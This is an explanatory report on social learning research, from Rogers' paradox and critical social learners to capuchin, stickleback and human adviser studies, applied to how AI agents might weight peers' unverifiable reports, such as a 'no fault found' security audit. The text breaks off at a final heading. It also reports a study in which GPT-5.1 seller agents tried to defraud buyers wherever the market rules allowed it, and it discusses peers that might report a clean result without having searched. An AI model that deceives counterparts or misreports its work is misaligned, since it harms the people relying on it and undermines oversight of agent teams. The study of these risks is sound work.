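# Reliability-weighted copying: how far social learning research can guide AI agents that cannot verify their peers' claims

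## What does it mean to copy by reliability, and what can an AI agent not check?

Social learning is learning from what others do or say, rather than by one's own trial and error. Rats come to prefer an unfamiliar food after smelling it on another rat's breath, young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts from their elders, and people in a town they don't know look for the restaurant with a queue. Biologists, psychologists and economists have studied for decades when a learner gains by copying others and whom it should copy.

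A similar question now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Agents increasingly work in groups. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes these groups as moving from demonstrations into production work, where one model acts on another's output with limited human review. The receiving agent has to decide how much weight to give a peer's result, often without being able to check it.

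### When, whom and what to copy

In *Social Learning Strategies*, a review of the field, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) define social learning as any learning that is helped by watching another individual, interacting with it, or coming across its products. A written report is such a product, so an agent that acts on a peer's report is copying, even if it doesn't imitate anything. An agent's private information is what it has found out or observed for itself (biologists also call this "personal" or "asocial" information), and its social information is what it gets through others.

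Copying spares learners the time, energy and danger of finding things out alone, but it also exposes them to information that is outdated or was always wrong. Kendal and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate copying is rarely beneficial, in part because a population of pure copiers stops producing information worth copying (the root of Rogers' paradox). Theory therefore predicts that learners will copy selectively. A social learning strategy is a rule for when, whom or what to copy, which a learner may follow without being aware of it.

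"When" strategies depend on the learner's own situation. Two of the best supported are to copy when finding out alone is difficult or risky and to copy when uncertain. In one experiment described by Kendal and colleagues, people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. Participants asked to see other people's answers more often on harder trials, and those with little confidence in their own answers relied on others most.

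"Who" strategies select a source to copy, which the literature calls a demonstrator or model. Learners may favour older, higher-ranking or more successful individuals, and many lists of these strategies also include copying the majority. These shortcuts can misfire. Villagers in Fiji trust a successful yam grower's advice on medicinal plants, though skill at growing yams may have little to do with knowledge of medicine. AI agents are also better at some tasks than others. In their paper on *Σ-Mem*, a system that keeps a running record of which agents to trust, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) note that a peer can be dependable at mathematics and still fail at answering questions from retrieved documents.

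A learner using a "what" strategy judges the behaviour, regardless of who performs it. For example, sticklebacks and chimpanzees adopt another individual's solution when it yields more food than their own.

Payoff-biased copying means copying the behaviour or the individual seen to do best, so it can be a "what" or a "who" strategy. The learner has to see the payoff. Reliability-weighted copying means giving each source influence in proportion to how often the learner estimates it to be right. The learner needs some estimate of each source's record, and it combines several sources, including itself, instead of picking one. *When to use social information*, a paper on group-living animals, holds that individuals do something similar, drawing on personal and social information according to how reliable each is.

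### A search that nobody has time to repeat

Suppose a coordinating agent must decide by six in the evening whether to release an update to a payment system. A peer agent has spent eight hours searching the new code for security flaws and reports "no fault found", and the coordinator has twenty minutes left to decide.

If the peer had found a flaw, it could name the line of code and supply an input that triggers the problem, and the coordinator could run that input in seconds. A report of no fault comes with no comparable evidence. The peer could have given the same report after searching well, searching the wrong half of the code, misreading a tool's output, or stopping after an hour. A log of the search would help the coordinator tell some of these cases apart, but it would mostly show where the peer looked rather than what it missed there.

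Feng and colleagues give two general reasons why an agent in the coordinator's position may be unable to verify a peer's claims. The first is that the evidence can be missing. In their example, a question-answering task, the peers' answers rest on a source text that the central model cannot see, so several confident and mutually consistent answers all look plausible. The second is that judging an answer can be as hard as producing it, even when the evidence is available. The payment update is the second kind of case, because the coordinator has all the code and lacks only the eight hours it would need.

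### Four grades of checkability

Reports differ in what it would take to verify them, and most fall into one of four grades.

| Grade | A peer agent's report | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | "This function returns 12 for the input 5" | Run the function |
| Checkable at a cost | "None of these 400 contracts has a non-compete clause" | Read the contracts again |
| Checkable only later | "The server will cope with Friday's traffic" | Wait until Friday |
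| Never checkable | "Last night's restart prevented an outage" | Nothing: nobody can rerun the night without the restart |

Economists classify goods in a closely similar way, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) summarises. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying, and learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. Credence goods are services such as car repair or medical treatment, where the customer may be unable to judge even afterwards whether the service was the one needed. The match with the four grades is loose at the bottom end, because a car owner does learn whether the car now runs. The owner does not learn whether a smaller repair would have been enough, which, like the question about last night's restart, depends on what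 would have happened otherwise.

The grade of a claim also depends on who receives it and when. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there may be no credence problem. They also repeat the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The customer can then see that the mechanic replaced something and, with enough skill, that the old part was defective. Similarly, an agent can ask a peer for test output along with its verdict, which moves part of the claim up a grade or two.

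A claim is unverifiable if the receiving agent cannot establish whether it is true before it must act, or if checking it would take more effort than it is worth. This excludes claims of the first grade, which the agent should simply check. Claims of the second grade qualify only when checking would take too much time or too many resources. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on its possible benefit. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) observes that a reliable partner's work may still deserve a check when an error would be severe, while checking an unreliable partner's work brings little if the result could not change the decision. Claims of the third and fourth grades always qualify. An agent can compare a third-grade claim with the later outcome and adjust its trust in the peer, but it never gets that feedback on a fourth-grade claim.

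The payment update falls into more than one of these grades. At six o'clock the coordinator could check the report, but doing so would take too many resources. Afterwards, the coordinator can learn only that the report was wrong, for example if thieves exploit a flaw in March. A year without a theft would not prove the report right, because the code may still contain a flaw that nobody has found.

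### How a report moves belief

A report the agent cannot check may still be good evidence. How good it is depends on three quantities, which are easy to see in a count of cases with invented numbers.

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 updates like this one contain a serious flaw. Before reading the peer's report, the coordinator should think the update 80 per cent likely to be sound, and this starting belief is called the prior. Suppose also that the peer finds the flaw in 15 of the 20 bad updates and misses it in the other five, and that it passes 76 of the 80 sound updates and raises a false alarm on the other four. The peer will then report "no fault found" for 81 of the 100 updates, 76 of which are sound. After reading that report, the coordinator should be about 94 per cent confident that the update is sound.

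The peer's report is informative because the peer writes "no fault found" for 95 per cent of sound updates but only 25 per cent of flawed ones. The report is therefore nearly four times as probable if the code is sound as if it is flawed. This figure, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the report should move belief away from the prior. If the ratio is one, the report should not change belief at all.

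Reliability is the probability that a source's report is correct, but a single figure for it can mislead. The peer just described is right in 91 cases out of 100. A second peer that writes "no fault found" every time, without searching, is right in 80, because 80 of the 100 updates are sound. A coordinator that weighted the two peers in proportion to these scores would treat them almost alike, even though the second peer's reports have a likelihood ratio of one and so provide no information about whether an update is sound. To weight a peer properly, the coordinator needs to know its accuracy on sound updates and on flawed ones separately.

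### The proposal, and what it assumes

This report examines the proposal that an AI agent that cannot verify its peers' claims should weight those peers the way good social learners weight the individuals they learn from. The agent should rely on its own information when that is good, and on others when finding out alone is difficult or risky, or leaves it uncertain. Among its peers, it should give more influence to those it has reason to think are right more often. Engineers have already built systems like this. In one version of Feng and colleagues' system, peers vote on an answer, and each vote is weighted by that peer's past record on similar tasks. But success on a benchmark does not establish that the research on animals and people applies to AI agents. Much of that research depends on conditions that a group of AI agents may not meet, three of which matter most.

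A learner can copy successful peers only if it can tell who they are. Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, point out that simulations and experiments usually display other participants' scores, while in most real situations success is hidden. Some work on AI also makes success visible. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), language model agents choose whether, when and whom to copy, and an agent that observes a peer learns both what the peer did and what reward it got. Feng and colleagues similarly build their record of each peer from correctness labels that arrive from outside after every decision. The coordinator with the payment update has only the peer's claim, without a score or label to check it against.

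People can manage without visible scores to some extent. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a student in a large food court sees someone linger over a meal at one of the food trucks and infers that the food there is good. Others can't see the diner's enjoyment directly, but they can see how it affects the diner's behaviour.

**Demonstrators do not manipulate what others see.** The diner is not trying to communicate. Biologists call information that an individual gives off incidentally a cue, and information that it produces in order to communicate a signal. *Social Information Transmission in Animals* also draws this distinction. Cues are hard to fake without giving up the benefit of the behaviour itself. For example, someone who lingers over bad food to fool other diners has to eat bad food. A report is a signal, and an agent can write "no fault found" just as easily whether or not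 it searched.

Whether AI agents exploit this depends a good deal on their goals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services in which copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Only the sellers knew what each buyer needed. Where the rules allowed fraud, sellers tried to defraud buyers, whether they had default instructions or were told to pursue their own interest. In single encounters, telling sellers to care about fairness or the total benefit nearly eliminated the dishonesty. Buyers paid attention to prices but overlooked what sellers stood to gain by cheating, and letting them recognise individual sellers over 16 rounds had no consistent effect on honesty. These results show that an agent cannot assume the other party will report honestly just because that party is a language model, or because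 the agent keeps a record of past dealings. They do not establish that a peer on the coordinator's own team would lie, since it has no service to sell.

**Sources err independently.** If three peers each search the payment code and report no fault, the coordinator can count their reports as three pieces of evidence only to the extent that their mistakes are unrelated. Animals and people are somewhat sensitive to this. According to Kendal and colleagues, children and chimpanzees prefer a behaviour that three individuals each demonstrate to one that a single individual demonstrates three times, and how readily people conform depends on whether the demonstrators got their information separately or from one another.

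AI agents may not judge independently, because several often run on the same base model, the language model that generates their output, and so may share its blind spots. Feng and colleagues warn that agreement among peers can reflect correlated errors, meaning mistakes that the peers tend to make together. If the base model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, three agents searching for flaws may all miss it, and their three clean reports will be little better evidence than one.

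## When does copying pay, and who does the checking?

An honest, competent peer can still pass on bad information, because what it learned was true at the time but no longer is. If the peer copied the information from someone else, it may be older than it seems. How often this happens depends on how many group members copy, so whether copying benefits one learner depends on what the others do.

### Rogers' paradox

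Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied this problem with an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which does well if its behaviour suits current conditions. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, which study the environment and always find the right behaviour, but this takes time or energy or puts them in danger. The others are copiers, which avoid these burdens by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Conditions have a fixed chance of changing in each generation, and information from before a change has no value on average. Whichever way of learning is more successful becomes more common.

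Suppose, in an invented example, that the right behaviour is worth 10 points, finding it out subtracts 5, and conditions have a 20 per cent chance of changing each generation. An individual learner always ends up with 5 points. The first copier in a population of individual learners copies somebody who was right one generation ago, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being right and earns 8 points on average. This is more than a learner earns, so copying spreads.

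As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Suppose three quarters of the population copies. A copier has a 25 per cent chance of picking a learner, whose information is one generation old and has an 80 per cent chance of still being right. This route adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the copier's chance of being right. The copier may instead pick another copier that had picked a learner. That information is two generations old, so this route adds 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.12. Each longer route adds 0.6 times as much as the one before it, and the series (0.2 + 0.12 + 0.072 and so on) sums to 0.5. The copier is therefore right half the time and averages 5 points, no more than a learner.

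If a share p of the population copies and the chance of a change is u, a copier is right with probability (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)). For the example, this gives the following results.

| Share of the population that copies | Copier's average | Learner's average | Population's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Half | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Three quarters | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
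| Nine tenths | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The population settles where three quarters copy. Copying yields more points than learning below that share, so it spreads, and fewer points above it. At three quarters, everybody averages 5 points, the same as if nobody copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. The population would average more points if only half copied, but it does not stay there because a learner that switches to copying gains 1.7 points.

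Rogers concluded that if human culture helps people, it must do so because of something the model leaves out. The paradox also depends on a changing environment. In simulations from *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, copiers took over almost completely once the environment stopped changing, and the population did better than a population of individual learners. In a changing environment, halving the penalty for individual learning cut the share of copiers from about 80 to about 50 per cent.

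The table gives averages, but the accuracy of copied knowledge falls sharply after a change and then recovers. By the formula McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) give in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, a copier in the example's settled population would have a 25 per cent chance of being right one generation after a change, 44 per cent after two and 58 per cent after three. They also found that when conditions change over time, natural selection favours individuals that sometimes learn and sometimes copy over those that only do one. A mixed learner never loses everything when conditions change, and it still gains from copying while they are stable. This is an advantage because lineages grow by multiplication, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. It should carry over to AI agents only where a single failure is similarly hard to recover from.

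### Copy, test, and learn alone if the copy fails

*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a remedy, the critical social learner, who copies first, tests the copied behaviour, and learns alone only if it fails.

Suppose one critical learner joins the settled population of the example and testing is free. Half of its copies are good and earn it 10 points each. It discards the others and loses 5 points learning the right behaviour each time, which leaves it with 5. It averages 7.5 points, while everybody else averages 5. It also gives the next generation better behaviour to copy, because it replaces each outdated behaviour it finds with a current one.

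*Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011), a review of theory and experiments, reports that critical social learners outcompete pure copiers and, under most circumstances, individual learners. Critical social learners also raise the fitness of the whole population across a broad range of conditions. Pure copiers do better only in the narrow set of cases where learning alone is very hard but any of several available options would work reasonably well.

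The critical learner's advantage comes entirely from the test. If the test caught only half of the bad copies, the learner in the example would average 6.25 points instead of 7.5. If it caught none, the learner would average 5, the same as an ordinary copier. Critical social learning therefore has less advantage over ordinary copying as claims become harder to verify, and no advantage when nobody can verify them.

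Timing causes the same difficulty. As Rendell and colleagues point out, such strategies assume that the learner knows immediately how well a behaviour works. A farmer whose neighbours all plant potatoes must decide whether to plant them too, but will not know for months whether another crop would have earned more. The coordinator with the payment update has a similar problem, since a missed flaw may be discovered only when thieves exploit it.

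### Why heavy copiers won a tournament

Rogers' copiers adopt whatever a random individual does. Real demonstrators usually choose what they do, which can make copying them much more valuable. The clearest evidence comes from the social learning strategies tournament, a computer competition with results published in 2010. Entrants submitted rules for when an agent should copy others or find things out for itself.

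Rendell and colleagues describe the simulated world as a "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player faces many options with unknown payoffs. There were 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff, and the payoffs could change over time. A population of 100 agents lived in this world, each following one of the submitted strategies. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

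- INNOVATE: learn one new behaviour, chosen at random, and its payoff.
- OBSERVE: watch one or more agents that are using a behaviour, and learn what it is and what it pays.
- EXPLOIT: use a behaviour the agent already knows, and collect the payoff.

Agents earned only when they played EXPLOIT, so they gave up potential earnings in every round they spent learning. Agents that earned more per round of life were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring nearly always inherited their strategy.

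The winning strategy learned almost exclusively through OBSERVE, and when the best strategies competed with one another, very little of the learning was individual. OBSERVE and INNOVATE moves each used up a round, but copying did better because agents usually exploited the best behaviour they knew. An observer therefore drew from behaviours that other agents had already tried and kept, while an innovator drew at random from all 100. Because the demonstrators had unintentionally filtered the information, even indiscriminate copying did better than trial and error.

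Copying was also beneficial when it was extremely error-prone. One reason was that agents built up a repertoire of several behaviours, so they could quickly switch to another if a copied one turned out badly. This works only if agents can tell when a behaviour has turned out badly. In the tournament, they found out each time they collected a payoff.

An AI agent that receives a report may have neither the filter nor the safety net. If a peer builds its own software on a certain code library, its choice is filtered much as in the tournament, because the peer would suffer from a bad one. A report of "no fault found" is not filtered this way, because the peer loses nothing by sending it. The tournament also doesn't show how to weight peers by their reliability. Rendell and colleagues say it provided no information about whom to copy, because agents could not identify one another.

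### Different kinds of uncertainty

Some kinds of uncertainty make copying less useful, although people often say that learners should copy when they are uncertain. In *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of uncertainty in one model. Their agents chose repeatedly among two to ten behaviours, one of which gave a payoff 90 per cent of the time and the others less often. All agents learned by trial and error. Social learners also started with the payoff estimates of a successful member of the previous generation. They treated these estimates as a single observation, so later experience could outweigh them. For each combination of conditions, Turner and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and counted how often social learning took over the population.

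Frequent change in the environment made social learning less likely to take over, as Rogers' model would suggest. Having more behaviours to choose from made it more likely, for two reasons. A lone learner has little chance of quickly finding the best of ten options, and outdated advice does less damage when there are many options than when there are only two, where it is always wrong. With ten options, social learning could take over even when the environment was more likely than not to change between generations.

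Fewer opportunities to learn by trial and error also favoured social learning in most cases, since agents with enough time would find the best behaviour anyway. Similar payoffs had mixed effects. When the inferior behaviours yielded a payoff 80 per cent of the time, agents struggled to tell which behaviour was best, so they had less accurate information to pass on. But choosing wrongly also reduced their payoffs only slightly, so natural selection for or against social learning was weak.

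The coordinator's situation resembles the conditions that favour copying in two respects. A flaw could be in a great many places in the code, and twenty minutes allow very few attempts to find it. However, every agent in this model sees a payoff after each action and can gradually correct bad advice. Turner and colleagues argue that this ability to recover explains why copying can succeed in environments that change so often. The coordinator must decide once, with no payoff to learn from beforehand.

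### The paradox with AI systems in the population

Several researchers have recently added AI systems to Rogers' model. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could learn individually, copy another person, or consult an AI system. The AI learned from everybody at once, in that its chance of being right was set to the population's average after each round. Consulting it carried no penalty. In the long run, about 58 per cent of people behaved correctly, which was no better than in a population of only individual learners. Lowering the AI's penalty or raising its accuracy, relative to copying another person, did not change this.

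They then tried two ways of using the AI more carefully. In one, people could consult it only when it was more likely to be right than they were to succeed on their own. Their reliance on the AI fell sharply, but the population did no better. In the other, people consulted the AI and then learned individually if its answer failed, as critical social learners do. This raised the population's performance, though by less when the world changed very quickly. The improvement depends on the assumption, stated in the paper's appendix, that people can tell whether what they learned from the AI worked.

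This result matters for reliability-weighted copying because an agent that weights a peer by its record also judges the source rather than the particular answer. Judging the source may well help the agent that does it, but it did not help the group in this simulation, probably because people were already moving towards whichever way of learning worked better.

The simulation had only one AI system, however, and choosing a source in advance can do more when the sources differ. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems. One learned from the people who had copied in the previous round, another from those who had learned individually, and the third from everybody. When people chose at random how to learn and from whom, 57.8 per cent of the population behaved correctly in the long run. The figure rose to 92.6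 per cent when an orchestrator, a program that tracked the expected performance of every source, directed each person to the best one within reach.

This is the strongest support in these models for choosing sources by their reliability. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that orchestration is worthwhile only if the agents differ in performance or cost, which may explain why choosing in advance achieved so little with a single AI. But their method estimates each agent's reliability by counting its right and wrong answers, which an orchestrator could not do if it received only unverifiable reports.

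Collins and colleagues also considered what happens if relying on an AI erodes people's skills, assuming that each consultation reduced a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth. Critical social learning worked less well because people who rejected the AI's answer were worse at finding a better one. Performance recovered when people could also copy one another, even though this carried a larger penalty than consulting the AI, because the population gradually shifted away from the AI.

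In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) connects Rogers' paradox to model collapse, the loss of knowledge when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. Le separates two causes. Copies can be inaccurate, so that rare knowledge disappears even if the world stays the same. They can also be accurate but out of date, the problem Rogers described.

To study outdated copies, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained successive generations of a small language model on sentences about where they lived. In one set of runs, 30 per cent of each generation's training text was up to date and the previous model had written the rest. Each person had a 40 per cent chance of moving between generations. Models that started afresh from the same original network gave an outdated city for 8 per cent of people, while models that continued from their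 predecessor's network did so for 21 per cent. For models that received only current text, the figure was at most 3 per cent. When nobody moved, models that continued from their predecessor's network answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, against 19 per cent for those that started afresh. This suggests that keeping memory can make an agent give more outdated answers when facts change, even if it improves accuracy when they don't.

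Le then asks who would keep supplying the up-to-date text. In a mathematical model, people can find facts out for themselves, which takes effort, or ask an AI model trained on what people write. If the effort is the same for everyone, reliance on the AI grows until asking it is worth no more than finding out. In the running example, where the effort of finding out cancels half the value of a right answer, the AI would be right half the time. Some people must keep finding things out, and the share who must do so doubles if the AI writes half of the next model's training text. More fresh text is also needed if the AI gives whatever answer is most common in its training text, because outdated statements can outnumber new ones. In one of Le's simulations, this raised the share of fresh text needed from 12 to 32 per cent.

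The strict paradox disappears when learning is harder for some people than for others, because people who learn easily keep doing it while the rest gain from asking the AI. In Le's example, the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. This is encouraging for groups of AI agents, which can differ a great deal in how easily they can get information. For example, an agent with access to a company's database can look up a figure that its peers could only estimate. But Le has not tested this part of the theory with trained models or real users, and all of these theoretical models leave out much of how actual AI agents behave.

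### Leaving the checking to others

A learner that checks what it copies does all the work of checking, while everyone who later copies from it also benefits. The tournament showed a similar problem, as the most successful strategies did worse in populations of their own kind than alongside strategies that supplied new information. Rendell and colleagues compare this to a cooperation dilemma in which innovators contribute to a common stock of knowledge and copiers use it without contributing.

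Le's equations can be used to calculate how serious the problem is for checking. They assume a perfect test, which identifies every bad copy. The table applies them to the running example, in which a right answer earns 10 points and learning alone subtracts 5.

| Cost of testing a copy | Average if everyone tested | What happens when each learner does what pays best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.5 | Everyone tests and averages 8.5 |
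| 1.5 points | 7.5 | About 58 per cent test, and everyone averages 7.0 |
| 3 points | 6.0 | Nobody tests, and everyone averages 5.0 |

When a test takes 1.5 points from a learner, a population in which everyone tests provides such good information that a learner can do better by skipping the test. As more learners skip it, the information gets worse, until learners do equally well whether or not they test. When a test takes 3 points, the loss is larger. Everyone would be better off if all of them tested, but no individual gains by testing, and the population returns to Rogers' original result. With these numbers, universal testing would benefit the group if each test took less than 4 points, but learners have a reason of their own to test only if it takes less than 2.5.

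When a claim is so hard to verify that the only test is to repeat the work behind it, testing takes as much work as learning alone, and a learner might as well skip the report. For the payment update, a full test would be another eight-hour search. If five other agents also depend on the update, each has a reason to leave the test to the others, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that one of them has already run it.

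AI agents can avoid this dilemma, which arises because each learner spends its own effort and does what benefits it most. A company that runs all six agents pays for all their work and gets all the benefit, so it can have one agent search and send the result to the rest. The problem returns if the company rewards each agent only for finishing its own task quickly, or if the agents belong to different companies.

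## How do animals and people choose whom to copy?

In Rogers' model, copiers pick somebody at random, and agents in the tournament could not tell one another apart. Real animals and people are more selective. How they choose depends on what they can see, and in the simplest case they can watch others succeed or fail.

### Copying what visibly works

Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, gave panamá fruit to a group of 25 wild capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica. The fruit's fatty seeds lie behind a hard husk and stinging hairs. Few panamá trees grow in the group's territory, so most of the monkeys had little or no experience of the fruit, but several adults had come from groups that ate it often. The researchers put out fruits on 75 days and recorded which technique each monkey used to open them,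 how long it took and which other monkeys were watching.

The monkeys tried seven techniques on more than 1,400 fruits. The best was splitting the fruit along its seam with the canine teeth, which worked 89 per cent of the time and took 70 seconds on average. Chewing a hole took about five and a half minutes and worked two thirds of the time. An immigrant male introduced the canine technique, which became the group's most common. Two experienced adults, one of them the alpha male, switched to it.

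To work out why it spread, Barrett and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the monkeys' choices. In the model, a monkey chooses technique i with probability

P(i) = (1 − γ) × I(i) + γ × S(i)

Here I(i) depends on the monkey's own payoffs from each technique, S(i) depends on what it has seen others do in the previous two weeks, and γ is the weight it gives to social information. S(i) is proportional to N(i)^f × e^B(i), where N(i) is how often the monkey has seen technique i. If f is 1, the monkey copies techniques in proportion to how often it sees them. If f is above 1, it favours the majority's technique, and if f is below 1, it gives rare techniques extra weight. B(i) adds up the other cues, such as how quickly the technique opened the fruit and the age and rank of the monkey using it.

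The estimate of f was 0.38, so a technique that a monkey saw four times as often as another got only about 1.7 times the weight. The payoff cue had the largest weight, 1.02, followed by the demonstrator's age at 0.69, while rank hardly mattered. These estimates are uncertain. For example, the payoff weight has a standard deviation of 0.84, so the true effect could be much smaller. There is stronger evidence that the monkeys learned from one another at all, because models with social learning fitted the data far better than a model of individual learning alone. Social information typically had a weight of only 0.14 in each choice, but this can be enough to decide which technique spreads if monkeys seldom discover a good one on their own.

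Results from children and chimpanzees are mixed. In *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*, Vale, Flynn and colleagues (2017) gave 90 children aged four and five and 69 captive chimpanzees tokens to exchange for rewards. Participants first learned what one kind of token was worth, then watched a trained companion exchange a second kind, and could then use either. A good reward was four pieces of apple for a chimpanzee or four sparkly stickers for a child, and a poor one was a piece of carrot or one small sticker.

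Children were most likely to use the companion's token when it earned a good reward and their own earned a poor one. Chimpanzees were more willing to try the other kind of token when their own earned a poor reward, but seemed not to consider what the companion had earned. This difference between the species is tentative, because statistical models that took the rewards into account predicted the choices no better than models that ignored them. Vale and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees did rely more on others who got better rewards.

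The chimpanzees' apparent rule, "copy if dissatisfied", is relevant when others' success is hidden, because the learner only has to know its own payoff. Kendal, Coolen and Laland report in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* that, in theory, the rule works as well as comparing one's own payoff with somebody else's. But the rule covers only when to copy, and in the theoretical version the dissatisfied learner copies a random individual.

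### Weighing others against one's own experience

A learner's own experience may contradict what others are doing. Van Bergen, Coolen and Laland (2004), in *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source*, created such conflicts experimentally. For six days, sticklebacks learned for themselves which of two feeders gave more food. The same feeder was better in every session for one group, but in only 78 or 56 per cent of sessions for other groups. Each fish then watched other fish feed for ten minutes, with the better feeder now at the opposite end of the tank. It could see how often the others pecked at the food, but not the food itself.

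In a second experiment, all the fish had consistent training, and the researchers varied how many days passed before the conflicting demonstration. The table shows how many fish still went first to the feeder their own experience favoured.

| The fish's own experience | Fish that followed it |
|---|---|
| Same feeder better in every session | 19 of 23 |
| Better in 78 per cent of sessions | 10 of 20 |
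| Better in 56 per cent of sessions | 7 of 20 |
| Consistent, 1 day old | 19 of 23 |
| Consistent, 3 days old | 13 of 22 |
| Consistent, 5 days old | 10 of 20 |
| Consistent, 7 days old | 4 of 22 |

Fish clearly followed their own experience when it was consistent and recent, and other fish when their own experience was a week old. The groups in between showed no significant preference, so unreliable experience stopped the fish from favouring their own knowledge but did not make them clearly favour the other fish. Those in the 56 per cent group had probably never learned which feeder was better.

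Forgetting could explain the result after seven days. Van Bergen and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because a closely related species can remember a feeding place for up to eight days. Fish tested after one, three or five days did remember something, since they followed the others less often than fish with no experience of their own. An AI agent's own information can also become less reliable with age. An agent that tested a piece of software last week may have less reason to overrule a peer that tested it this morning.

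### Learning how far to trust an adviser

A learner that finds out whether each piece of advice was right can estimate an adviser's reliability from prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what happened. Suppose a person thinks an adviser has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and corrects this estimate by a fifth of each error. If the next piece of advice is right, the estimate rises by a fifth of the remaining 30 points, to 76 per cent, and if it is wrong, the estimate falls by a fifth of 70 points, to 56 per cent. A mistake therefore lowers the estimate for a trusted adviser more than a success raises it. Recent advice also affects the estimate more than old advice does.

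People appear to learn about advisers in roughly this way. *Who Knows?* (Heyes, 2016) reports that brain-imaging studies have found that people use the same computations, based on prediction errors, for information from other people as for rewards they experience themselves. Two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, are central to learning about these two sources in parallel. Another region combines what people have learned when they choose.

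Behaviour also suggests that people keep the two estimates separate. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020), participants saw a picture of a partner while choosing between options that could give them an electric shock. Some partners looked towards the harmful option, while others looked at an option at random. Participants later saw the same partners with new options. The model that best explained their choices learned separately how safe each option was and how reliable each partner was, then combined the two. A separate estimate of an adviser's reliability is useful because it can carry over to questions on which the adviser has no record yet.

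Besides relying on their experience with an adviser, people may value following advice in general, for example out of respect, as *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* points out. In an online experiment with 1,492 participants, *Trusting and learning from others* (Hertz, Bell and Raihani, 2021) found that people were more likely to follow advice immediately than to copy a choice they had observed, although highly paranoid participants followed advice less. Over the longer term, some participants relied fully on social information while others went back to trial and error.

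Advice can also change how people value the outcomes they would use to judge it. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) found that advice given once, before people started learning, had a lasting influence on their choices. The best explanation was that people valued an outcome more highly if it came from the recommended option. In simulations, learners with this bias collected more rewards than learners that only started with higher expectations of that option. But a learner with this bias could also overrate its adviser by counting mediocre results as successes.

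### When only the choices are visible

All of these ways of judging a source depend on knowing outcomes. Burke, Tobler and colleagues tested what changes when the outcomes are hidden (*Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, 2010). Their 21 participants repeatedly chose between two pictures, one of which led to a good result 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Before choosing, they could sometimes see another player's choice, and sometimes also its result.

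Participants made the same choice as the other player in 66 per cent of trials when they saw only the choice, but in 41 per cent when they also saw the outcome. They chose the better picture most often when they saw both, but seeing only the choice still helped them do better than learning alone. People can therefore benefit from seeing the choices of someone whose results they never see, although these participants could also correct themselves because they saw the result of every choice they made.

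People do not always copy more when results are hidden. Heyes describes an experiment in which participants copied popular choices when they could see other people's payoffs and unpopular choices when they could not. They may have copied unpopular choices to avoid joining a herd, in which many people make the same choice only because others have made it. Burke's participants watched a single player, so they had no herd to avoid.

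*Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation* (Selbing and Olsson, 2017) explains why knowing a demonstrator's ability should matter most when outcomes are hidden. A visitor to a new city who can see only which restaurants people choose should copy locals rather than other tourists. If the visitor can also see the diners' faces as they eat, whether they are locals or tourists matters less, because even a tourist's disgust suggests that the food is bad.

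Their experiment did not test this prediction, since the 43 participants saw both choices and outcomes. The researchers told one group that the two demonstrators were good at avoiding electric shocks, and the other group that they were bad at it. In fact, each group watched one demonstrator who learned the task well and one who chose at random. The demonstrators' real ability had no clear effect on how well participants learned. But participants who expected poor demonstrators learned less well, even though the demonstrators' outcomes were useful whether or not the demonstrators were skilled. These participants were also less accurate about how many shocks the demonstrators had received, probably because they had paid less attention.

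An AI agent would repeat the participants' mistake if it ignored everything from a peer with a low reputation. A low reputation should reduce the weight the agent gives to the peer's bare conclusions, but the peer may also have sent test output or a document that the agent can judge for itself.

### Prestige, confidence, majorities and past accuracy

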